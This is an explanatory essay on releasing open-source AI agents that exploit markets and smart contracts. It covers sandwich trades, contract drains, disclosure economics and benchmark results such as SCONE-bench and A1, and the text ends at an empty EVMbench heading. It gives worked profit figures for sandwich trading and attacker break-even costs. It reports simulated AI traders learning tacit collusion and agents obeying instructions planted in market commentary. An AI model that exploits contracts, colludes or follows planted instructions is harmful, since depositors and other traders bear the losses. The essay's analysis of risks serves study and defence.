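# Publishing open-source agents that exploit weaknesses in markets and other economic systems

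## What these agents do and what it means to publish one

An economic exploit agent is a program in which an AI model looks for weaknesses in a market or another economic system and acts on them for gain. The weakness may be a wrong price, a gap in a set of rules, or a market with so little trading that one order moves the price. Traders have looked for such weaknesses for centuries and have used software to do it for decades. Language models have reduced the skill this takes. A model can read the rules, write the code, test it and correct its own mistakes, and a person who could do none of this can direct it in ordinary sentences. When a developer publishes such an agent as open source, anyone may copy, run and alter it. Whether that does more good than harm depends on what the agent does, who loses when it gains, and how much of it the developer releases.

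An agent consists of a model and a harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as "the system that enables a model to act as an agent". The harness is code that processes inputs, manages calls to software tools and returns results. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that handle money, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes older trading bots, which follow fixed rules, and chatbots that give advice but cannot trade. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since an agent can write a fixed-rule bot and leave the trading to it.

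### Wrong prices, loose rules and thin markets

A pricing error is a price that the seller would correct if they noticed it, or one that is inconsistent with the price of the same thing elsewhere. For example, someone might misplace a decimal point, or an exchange might update its quotes more slowly than its rivals.

A loophole is a gap between what a rule permits and what its makers meant to permit. Agents can come across loopholes without special tools. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. The model found a loophole that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, so it failed the test as written.

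A thin market has so little trading that a small order moves the price. Prices there go stale because few people are checking them, and it costs little to manipulate them.

### Four terms from blockchains

Much of the evidence about exploit agents comes from blockchains, where the records are public and a flaw often has a price in dollars.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on such contracts in research programs run by MATS and Anthropic, note that the code is public and that the contracts make payments without human involvement. Developers deploy the code permanently, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, so a mistake can remain exploitable by anyone who finds it. Smart contracts routinely secure more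 than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts. Many DeFi exchanges trade from a pool of two assets supplied by depositors instead of keeping a list of buy and sell orders, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent that writes trading bots, describes the most common design as background. In this design, a pool of x dollars and y tokens pays out y × q / (x + q) tokens for q dollars, ignoring fees. For example, a pool with $10,000 and 100 tokens implies a price of $100. An order for $1,000 buys about 9.1 tokens at an average of $110 each and raises the price to $121. The same order would raise the price by only 20 cents in a pool a hundred times as large, which is why the small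 pool is called a thin market.

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of the subject, defines it for a single blockchain as the largest profit that any ordering of any subset of the pending transactions would yield. It traces the idea to a pseudonymous trader, pmcgoohan, who warned of the problem in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched. Most of this research concerns Ethereum. Specialists known as searchers run bots that look for these opportunities. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) lists their three most common strategies as arbitrage, sandwich trades and liquidation. Liquidation means repaying part of a failing loan in return for the borrower's collateral at a discount.

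In a sandwich trade, a bot detects a large pending order, buys just before it and sells just after. The bot's owner doesn't need to know what the token is worth. If a user is about to spend $1,000 in the small pool from the earlier example and the bot spends $500 first, the user receives about 8.3 tokens instead of 9.1. The bot then sells its tokens for about $597, a gain of $97 before fees. The worst price the user has agreed to accept limits their loss.

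### Who loses

A bot that closes price gaps and a bot that sandwiches users' trades use many of the same techniques, so who ends up with less is a better guide to a bot's harm than how it works.

| Conduct | Who loses | Effect on prices | Usual legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a price gap between venues | Traders or depositors on the wrong side of the gap | Venues move toward agreement | Lawful |
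| Buying at an obvious mistake | The seller who made it | Almost none | Disputed; seldom a crime, but the seller may be able to cancel |
| Worsening another trader's price | The person whose order was waiting | No gain in accuracy | Disputed on blockchains; unlawful for a broker handling a client's order |
| Moving a price to collect elsewhere | Whoever pays out on the false price | Less accurate | A crime in regulated markets |
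| Draining funds through a code flaw | The contract's depositors or owners | No gain in accuracy | A crime |

For the first row, suppose a token costs $100 on one venue and $103 on another. An agent buys ten units on the first for $1,000, sells ten on the second for $1,030, and keeps $30 before fees. The money comes from the people on the other side of the two trades, who could have traded with each other at a price in between. The sellers on the first venue lost $30 if the token was really worth $103, the buyers on the second lost $30 if it was worth $100, and each group lost $15 if it was worth $101.50. All of them traded at a price they had offered or accepted.

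The agent's buying pushes the lower price up and its selling pushes the higher one down, so the gap narrows. Both prices can still be wrong, but the next trader is less likely to deal at the worse of the two. The opportunity is also smaller than the price gap suggests. A fee of 1.5 percent on each trade would come to $30.45 and wipe out the gain. If the cheaper venue were the small pool described above, ten tokens would cost $1,111 before fees, not $1,000. The agent would do best to stop after about one and a half tokens, earning a little over $2 before fees.

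The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, is more critical of MEV as a whole. Its *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) describes MEV as a zero-sum game in which the extractor's profit is somebody else's loss. That is correct for the $30 itself, but it leaves out what later traders gain from the narrower gap, although ESMA acknowledges this benefit of arbitrage in the same article.

In the second row, there is much less benefit to offset the transfer. Suppose a shop lists a $900 laptop at $9, and an agent buys fifty before anyone notices. It pays $450 for goods that normally sell for $45,000, so if the shop honors the orders, $44,550 passes from the shop to the buyer. (If the shop can restock at $750 a machine, its cash loss is $37,050.) The laptop's value was already known, so the orders reveal only that the listing is wrong, and a single order or an email would have been enough for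 that. The other forty-nine orders transfer $43,659 without helping to correct the price.

Buying something at a mistaken price is seldom a crime, but in many legal systems the seller can cancel the sale if the buyer knew, or plainly should have known, about the mistake. The owner of an agent instructed to find such mistakes will have trouble claiming not to have known.

Opinion divides most over sandwich trades. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (2025) reflects a common view among researchers that arbitrage and liquidation generally help markets work, while sandwiching is manipulative. ESMA notes that in traditional markets, trading ahead of a client's order is unlawful because it exploits non-public information and breaches a duty to the client. Defenders of the practice on blockchains answer that the waiting orders are public. ESMA calls that argument flawed because some operators see orders earlier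 than others, and whoever assembles a block temporarily controls the sequence of transactions in it.

ESMA acknowledges that MEV has no legal definition, even though its own draft rules had called it potentially suspicious (CoinDesk, 2024). Under proposed guidelines summarized by the law firm Goodwin (2025), national supervisors should take account of MEV and front-running when they look for market abuse.

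Moving a price to profit elsewhere differs in that the visible trade may lose money. A trader might push up the price in a thin market because a loan or derivative elsewhere pays out according to that price. Regulated markets usually treat this as criminal manipulation because its whole purpose is to create a false price.

Draining a contract requires no view about prices and often no willing trading partner. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a DeFi exchange, to withdraw more than $120 million of other users' money. Xiao and colleagues call this stealing, and most prosecutors would agree. The same act can also protect people. When the agents in their study found a flaw in a small token contract, an independent white-hat (someone who exploits a flaw to protect its potential victims) withdrew the assets and returned them to their owners.

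### What a developer can release

"Publishing an agent" can mean several quite different things, and they leave different amounts of work for the person who downloads the result.

The least a developer can publish is a description of a flaw in one contract or rule. The reader still has to work out how to profit from it, and the description stops being useful to an attacker once somebody fixes the flaw. A test set gathers many old flaws so that researchers can measure how well agents find them. SCONE-bench, built by Xiao and colleagues, holds 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Because the contracts come from a public catalog, the test set gives an attacker little new information about any one flaw. However, any developer, including a malicious one, can use it to improve an agent.

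A harness supplies the tools, instructions and feedback, but the user still has to provide a model and often has to write the connection to live markets. A ready-to-run agent needs only a model and an account. For example, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that ARTEX, a hacking agent from August 2026, accepts any model and turns goals stated in words into commands. *What is ARTEX* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as usable by people with minimal computer skills. Unlike a description of a flaw, such an agent stays useful after the flaw is fixed, because it can look for another.

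Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are general-purpose and need a harness before they can trade. When a published harness depends on a commercial model, the model's provider keeps some control because it can refuse requests or close accounts. Once a model's weights are published, anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, where no company can do either.

Many research teams now release some parts of their work and hold back others, but they disagree about which parts to hold back. Xiao and colleagues published their test set first and promised the full harness within weeks. They acknowledged that attackers could use it, but argued that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools themselves, while defenders need them to check their own contracts. This argument is about counterfactual uplift, meaning what a release lets people do that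 they could not have done without it. It is fairly persuasive for skilled thieves, but much less so for people who have the same financial motive and lack the skill, because a ready-made harness adds the most to what they can do.

Wen and colleagues do the opposite, opening the part of their system that reasons about strategies and restricting the components that someone could reuse for live trading. It is unclear how much protection this gives. Their paper also offers a codebase and experimental scripts, so the protection depends on what they removed from the code. The system is also designed to write and repair bot code, which could help a user replace the missing components. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys that trap AI hackers, the researchers plan to release the test tasks and the defensive harness but withhold working exploits and the attackers' command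 logs. This choice is easier to defend because users can run the decoys without the exploits.

### Why one release becomes many agents

After a developer publishes a harness, users can replace the model inside it without changing the code. Xiao and colleagues ran ten models through the same setup. On flaws that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended, the share that the agents could exploit rose within a year from 2 percent to 55.88 percent, a figure that pools the successes of three models. Changing the model also changes how much an agent takes from a single flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 extracted $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Opus 4.5 extracted $3.5 million because it also found other places where the same weakness occurred. Both models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported that its Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on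 an updated version of the test set.

A safety review at the time of release tests the harness only with the models available then. A year later, the unchanged harness may do far more with newer models. Users can also switch to a model that accepts a task another refused, or to a cheaper one that they can afford to run against thousands of targets.

Changing the instructions alters whom the agent serves. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests agents on detecting, patching and exploiting smart contract flaws, tasks that require largely the same knowledge. SCONE-bench likewise lets a developer audit a contract before launch by running the attacking agent against it. In the system Wen and colleagues describe, the user states a high-level goal, and the harness rearranges its agents to search for new strategies, adapt old ones to a different exchange, or move them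 to another blockchain.

The same flexibility lets users move an agent from one row of the table to another. An arbitrage agent already compares prices, estimates how far an order will move them and places trades. A user who wants it to worsen other people's prices has to change its goal and perhaps some of its code, and a language model can help with both. A developer can instruct an agent to report flaws and never use them, but users of an open-source release can edit those instructions. Each edited version can become a code fork, an independent copy that remains if the developer deletes the original.

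## What economic theory says about publishing exploit agents

Publishing an exploit agent reveals how to find flaws, much as a security researcher does by announcing a bug, and it brings new competitors into a market. Economists have modeled these two effects separately. They designed the disclosure models for software that a company can repair, and the competition models mostly for traders who learn something true about what an asset is worth. An exploit agent may target a flaw that no company can repair, and may profit from it without learning anything about an asset's worth.

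### Disclosure as pressure on whoever can fix the flaw

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled when to disclose a software flaw. In their model, someone has found a flaw and told the vendor, the company that makes the software. A public body decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Attackers may find the flaw on their own during the secret period, and all of them know about it after disclosure.

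The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A disclosure deadline pushes it to patch sooner, because an unpatched flaw does more damage once it is public and some of that damage reaches the vendor. Arora and colleagues conclude that the public body should shorten the secret period to speed up the patch, and that in some cases the vendor will release the patch on the day of disclosure.

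Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose a patch takes at least 30 days to write, and each further day of delay saves the vendor $1,000. Customers lose an average of $2,000 a day while the flaw is secret and would lose $20,000 a day if it were public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses. While the flaw is secret, delay costs the vendor $200 a day and saves it $1,000, so it waits. After disclosure, delay would cost it $2,000 a day, so it has the patch ready by then if it can. The best deadline is therefore 30 days. A 90-day deadline adds 60 days of delay, in which customers lose $120,000 and the vendor saves $60,000. A 10-day deadline is even worse, because it exposes customers to the higher losses for 20 days without producing the patch any sooner.

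If nobody can write a patch, disclosure raises the daily loss from $2,000 to $20,000 until the users leave or the money is gone. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can pause or replace them, but others don't. An exchange can close a gap in its own rules, though perhaps slowly. Nobody is in charge of a thin market, and the only lasting remedy is more trading.

Users can sometimes protect themselves without a patch, for example by withdrawing their deposits. Arora and colleagues found that such workarounds strengthen the case for earlier disclosure but can also raise the total cost, because users who protect themselves can leave others worse off. This is a realistic worry in DeFi, where professionals read security warnings within minutes and small depositors may never see them.

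In this model's terms, publishing an agent sets the secret period to zero for every flaw it can find, including flaws in software that nobody has written yet. Vendors can use the agent to check new products before launch, but they get no private warning about flaws in products already in use.

A later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds a hacker who can search for unknown flaws and users who may decide that an update isn't worth installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is easy for the hacker. This makes sense, since secrecy does little to protect users from a flaw that a hacker could easily find. Because AI has made searching easy, the model gives a reason to disclose the individual flaws that an agent finds. It does not justify publishing the agent itself, because it takes the difficulty of searching as given, and a published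 agent makes searching easier.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) in response to the debate over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld. They noticed that AI researchers were defending publication with arguments borrowed from computer security, and asked when those arguments hold.

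Their framework compares what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Either side gains little from knowledge it would have obtained anyway or cannot apply. Defenders' gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing an ordinary software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

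A publication most benefits people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a release have different zones. A scientific insight helps experts most, while code helps less capable people, since experts could have written it from the paper. If the code works without any expertise, the zone extends down to complete beginners, which they call the "script kiddie" case. A ready-to-run agent is an example, and a language model that will customize the code on request extends the zone further.

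Shevlane and Dafoe say that developers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The defense that Xiao and colleagues gave for their release fails to do this. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They say developers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favor defenders less than vulnerability reports do, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social arrangements, which are hard to patch. Stock trading is one of their examples. They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

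Whether publishing an exploit agent does more to help defenders or attackers probably depends on its target. Before a smart contract launches, its developer can easily fix the code, so an agent that finds weaknesses is useful to defenders as well as attackers. After an irreversible launch, the same agent mostly helps thieves. Agents that manipulate thin markets help defenders even less, because the people who run those markets already know they are thin.

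The framework has no formula for weighing its factors, and it deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security. It therefore excludes the main argument for publishing an arbitrage agent, which is that if more people look for wrong prices, fewer should remain.

### Why the profit shrinks when everyone has the bot

Prices can never become completely accurate, according to Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, published in 1980. If they did, nobody could earn anything by researching them, so nobody would pay for the research that keeps them accurate. In the model, a trader can pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's return, or pay nothing and try to infer it from the price. Random changes in supply stop the price from revealing everything. Traders keep buying information until it is worth no more than it costs, and at that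 point

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know, so a value of 1 means the price reveals everything they know. The letter a stands for the traders' aversion to risk, and n for the ratio of the knowable variation in the return to the unknowable variation. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. Halving c, the cost of information, raises ρ² to about 0.95.

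A free exploit agent lowers c, the cost of information, so prices should become more accurate. Being informed also becomes less of an advantage, because prices reveal more of what informed traders know and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Grossman and Stiglitz expect trading to decline when information costs almost nothing, since people in their model trade because their beliefs differ.

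Exploit agents improve prices only if they learn something about what assets are worth, and agents that sandwich orders or drain contracts do not. Publishing strategies also reduces the reward for finding new ones. Traders who expect everyone to copy their work will tend to keep profitable strategies private and publish those that no longer make money, so a beginner who downloads a trading bot is probably getting one that its author no longer relies on.

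Some competition between traders adds very little to the accuracy of prices. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two securities that track the same American stock index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. Their prices briefly diverge many times a day. Competition raised the speed a trader needed to profit from these gaps, which typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

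Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market, in which exchanges process orders one at a time. When public news changes a security's value, the firm that posted the old price tries to cancel it while every other firm tries to trade on it. If N equally fast firms take part, the firm that posted the price loses this race with probability (N − 1)/N. Firms that post prices widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover these losses, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders into batches, for instance every tenth of a second, and filling each batch at a single price. Traders would then compete on price, and a tiny advantage in speed would be worth much less.

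The same logic applies to copies of one bot. Suppose a price gap is worth $30 and each attempt to capture it costs $1, whether or not it succeeds. If thirty identical bots try, each has a one-in-thirty chance of winning, so their owners break even on average. If 10,000 owners try because none can see the others, they spend $10,000 to collect the same $30. Where bots can bid for first place, as on Ethereum, two equally good bots are enough to push the price of that place to nearly $30.

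In a thin market, the copies can also push the price further from the price elsewhere. In the small pool described earlier, where a token costs $100 while it sells for $103 elsewhere, a single bot profits most by spending about $149, which raises the pool's price to $103. If ten copies each send that order at once, the price rises to $132, which is 28 percent above the price elsewhere. Together the ten owners pay about $154 more than their tokens are worth, and the pool's depositors gain that amount. A price limit on each order would prevent this, because the nine late orders would fail and their owners would lose only the fees.

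Most of the gain from a widely copied arbitrage bot therefore goes to people who don't run it. Exchanges and block producers collect fees and bids, model providers sell the computing, and later traders get better prices. An owner who improves the bot, or has a faster connection than other owners, may still profit.

Competition among bots that steal does not help the victims. If ten thieves race to empty one contract, its depositors lose as much as they would to one thief, and probably sooner. They do better only if a white-hat hacker wins the race.

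### Simulated traders that behave alike

The argument that copies compete their profits away assumes that they do compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests this assumption with simulated traders who know an asset's true value and repeatedly trade it against others who do not. Each trader is a program that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every trade size in every situation, and updates the relevant entry after each round. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

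They nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which moves the price less and leaves each of them more profit. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

If there is little random trading and many investors ignore news, the price shows whether someone has traded aggressively. The programs then settle into trading cautiously, but after a large price movement they all trade aggressively for a while, which in effect punishes any program that stopped being cautious. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

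In noisier markets the cause is a flaw in how the programs learn, called "artificial stupidity". If a program trades aggressively and gets an unlucky result, it sharply lowers its estimate of that strategy and seldom tries it again, so the mistake persists. If the result is lucky, it overrates the strategy, uses it often and soon corrects the error. Over time all the programs come to avoid aggressive trading, and each profits because the others trade less aggressively.

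Both routes make trading more expensive for everyone else and prices less accurate. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there is none. That is a fair point about the word, and it matters in court because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but investors get worse prices with or without an agreement.

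Collusion weakened as the number of informed traders rose, which favors publishing. Collusion should be harder with a tool that thousands of people use than with one that only three hedge funds have. It is uncertain how far this applies to current agents, because the programs that colluded learned only from their own profits, while a language model already has habits from its training.

Models from different companies can have similar versions of those habits. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by a gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more closely these remainders agreed, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference.

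This matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared ones do not. If N traders make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimate the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half of the variance. However, not all of what they measured is error. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and sensible traders might respond to those in similar ways.

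A published harness can make its users' agents act more alike, because it often determines what those agents read. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* reports an experiment in which agents received identical market data and could not communicate. Only the number of background documents they had in common varied. The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them.

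Similar behavior is harmless, and even useful, as long as the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market and replaced traders that acted at random with language models. Each time the models' share of traders increased, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce bubbles. The language models mostly priced the asset near its known value, even when every trader was a copy of the same model.

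The result reversed when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same misleading commentary, which put the asset's value 25 to 30 percent below what the agents' own signal indicated. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large when only language models traded as when only random traders did. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily the agents obey planted instructions. Obeying them is also a real weakness in an agent that reads public web pages.

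*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) estimates how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. Three recent models each sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run, and the trading pause that American exchanges use never started. Without fake news, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the May 2010 crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

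Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. Wang and Saxena also examined seven published trading agents and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. Developers could add such limits before release. Users can delete them, but they have less reason to delete a limit that protects their own money than a rule that protects strangers.

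All these results come from simulations or tests on past prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in live markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise found no studies of how large numbers of agents affect a market.

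### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer publishes an agent that can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, and 10,000 people download it. One percent of them, or 100 people, use it to attack. Two percent of the attackers succeed, and each of the two thefts costs the victim $20,000. Half of the attackers would have had another tool anyway, so the release adds one theft and $20,000 of harm, which is its counterfactual uplift for attackers. Fifty defenders also run the agent on their own contracts, and each has a 5 percent chance of preventing a $20,000 loss. On average they prevent two and a half thefts, worth $50,000, so the release does more good than harm.

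If 10 percent of attackers succeed, the release adds five thefts and $100,000 of harm, and the conclusion reverses. The release breaks even at a success rate of 5 percent.

| Change to the example | Added harm | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% of attackers succeed | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% of attackers succeed, and each defender's chance rises to 25% | $100,000 | $250,000 |
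| No attacker would have had another tool | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Half the defenders would also have had another tool | $20,000 | $25,000 |

A better model inside the harness may help both attackers and defenders, so it does not by itself determine whether the release is harmful on balance. If it multiplies both success rates by five, the release still does more good than harm. The balance shifts toward harm when attackers improve faster than defenders, for example because the remaining targets are contracts that nobody can repair.

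The discount for attackers who would have had another tool is questionable. Shevlane and Dafoe would not allow it if that tool would have come from another developer who published for the same reason, and the added harm would then be $40,000. A developer who claims the discount for attackers should also discount the benefit to defenders who would have had an alternative, such as a professional audit, which many can pay for.

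The size of the loss cancels out in the example because thefts and prevented losses are equally large. In practice, attackers can choose the richest targets, and a successful attacker may keep everything in the contract while an outside defender gets at most a reward. The paper introducing A1, an agent that attacks smart contracts, estimates that attackers can profit from flaws that expose much less money than defenders would need. Competition between attackers reduces their advantage, since identical agents tend to find the same flaws and two attackers cannot both steal the same money.

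Before release, a developer can measure how often the agent succeeds with current models. The share of downloaders who will attack is much harder to know, and in this example the harm is proportional to it. If 3 percent attacked instead of 1 percent, the added harm would be $60,000, and the release would do more harm than good even at the original 2 percent success rate.

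## Controlled tests of AI agents on smart contracts

Researchers can test how often an agent succeeds at stealing from smart contracts, and they can do it without risking anyone's money. They copy a blockchain onto a private computer as it stood just before a known theft, give the agent the contract that a thief later emptied, and check whether it can take the money from the copy. The result is easy to score because the agent either ends up with more money or doesn't. However, every contract in such a test has a flaw, so a high success rate doesn't mean the agent will often find flaws in contracts chosen at random.

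### Replays of past thefts

In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models up to eight attempts at each of 405 contracts, with an hour for each attempt. The harness supplied the contract's source code, details of its holdings, programming tools, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency to trade with. An exploit counted if the agent gained at least 0.1 units, a threshold that ruled out tiny arbitrage gains. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts, or 51 percent, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

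The models may have read about many of these thefts in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 1, 2025, when most of the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, which had training data up to June, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that were attacked after that, for $3.7 million. The models succeeded at least as often on the new cases as on the full set, so memory probably doesn't explain most of their successes.

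In Xiao and colleagues' test, current agents could reproduce more than half of the cataloged blockchain thefts of 2025 that relied on flawed code. Their conclusion that agents could have carried out more than half of all blockchain exploits that year is too broad, because they left out thefts that relied on deception or stolen keys, and their catalog contains only thefts that somebody had reconstructed. A human attacker had already taken the money in each case, so the test doesn't show that agents would have added to the losses.

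*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in May 2026 with 12 exploits that became known after January 1 of that year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded at all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next best model.

### Why a few cases dominate the totals

Two of the 19 contracts account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million in the original test. The other 17 account for roughly $370,000, an average of about $22,000 each. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested an agent called A1 on 36 contracts, and its results are just as lopsided. A1 took $9.33 million from 26 contracts, including $8.59 million from one.

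Real thefts follow the same pattern. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past incidents in which attackers took a total of $1.1 billion. The median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, and one theft of $513 million made up almost half the total.

How much an exploit earns depends mainly on how much money the contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between an exploit's complexity and its earnings. Even a simple mistake can be worth millions if the contract holds that much.

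As a result, a model's dollar total depends heavily on whether it solved two or three cases. In the May 2026 update, one contract was exploited only by Mythos Preview, and another only by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount Anthropic's models take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. With only 12 cases, one more large success can look like a doubling. The trend also can't last on a fixed set of contracts, because it would multiply the total by more than 100,000 in a year. The share of contracts a model exploits is a steadier measure of its skill, though the dollar total would matter more to a thief.

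### What a search costs

To test whether an agent could make money by searching for new flaws, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Both models found the same two flaws, each a missing safeguard, and the exploits were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5, the cheaper model, once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

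| | Whole scan | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running GPT-5 | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

The profit depended heavily on one of the two flaws. That flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so an agent that missed the first would have lost about $2,300. But the first flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money in the markets for that contract's token, and the whole scan would then have made almost $17,000. These profit and loss figures subtract only the fees for using the model, not the cost of the time people spent building and running the system.

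Almost all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Xiao and colleagues call their cost a rough upper bound, because an attacker could screen out unpromising contracts first. Providers charge by the amount of text a model processes, and over four generations of Claude models, the median amount for a successful exploit fell by about 70 percent. If the cost of the whole scan fell as much, the profit per exploit would rise from $109 to about $1,330. But that decline was measured in successful attempts, and a newer model won't necessarily stop sooner on a contract that has no flaw.

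Other people were already searching the same contracts. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### Attackers' and defenders' break-even points

Gervais and Zhou use a similar calculation to compare attackers with defenders. Suppose both sides run A1 at a cost c of $3 per contract. A share ρ of contracts, one in 1,000, have an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of reaching it first. The attacker takes the full value V of the exploit, while the defender earns a reward equal to a fraction b of it. The expected profit from each scan is then

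attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

The attacker breaks even when V is 2c/ρ, or $6,000. Gervais and Zhou set the defender's reward at 10 percent of V, so the defender breaks even when V is ten times as large, or $60,000. A successful attacker can also fund more scans than a successful defender, since a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans and the $10,000 reward pays for about 3,300.

The tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed reward, and it applies only to outsiders who scan other people's contracts for a living. Owners who scan their own contracts stand to save the full amount, so b is 1 and they break even at $6,000, the same as the attacker. If they scan before launch, they have no competition and the figure falls to $3,000. Outsiders are often worse off than the model assumes, because many small contracts offer no reward. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developers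 of the two flawed contracts they found. On the other hand, the model makes attacks look more attractive than they are, because it leaves out the risk of arrest, the cost of laundering the money and the chance that a faster bot will take it.

The scan of 2,849 contracts cost $1.22 per contract and found two flaws, so a lone attacker would break even if the average flaw were worth $1,738. With one equally good rival, the average flaw would have to be worth $3,476, and with nine, $17,380. The two flaws were worth $1,847 on average, so the search was profitable only if nobody else was running it. Publishing the harness would attract rivals.

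Delay also reduces an agent's chance of success. Gervais and Zhou estimate that A1 running on o3-pro, their best model, had a 46.5 percent chance of producing a working exploit before the historical attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared. The chance fell to 27 percent after a day's delay and 21 percent after a week's. (Their abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89 percent to 6–21 percent, but the first range is the chance of finishing in time, whether or not the exploit works, and the second is the chance of finishing in time with a working exploit.) Defenders using such an agent should therefore run it continuously.

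Gervais and Zhou revised the paper in January 2026, but they ran the experiments in June and July 2025 on models that are now well out of date. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. A1 reproduced 17 (63 percent) of 27 thefts that VERITE, an automated tool without a language model, had already reproduced. Skilled attackers therefore had a way to exploit these flaws before A1 existed, and A1's main advantage was probably ease of use.

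### EVMbench and its critics

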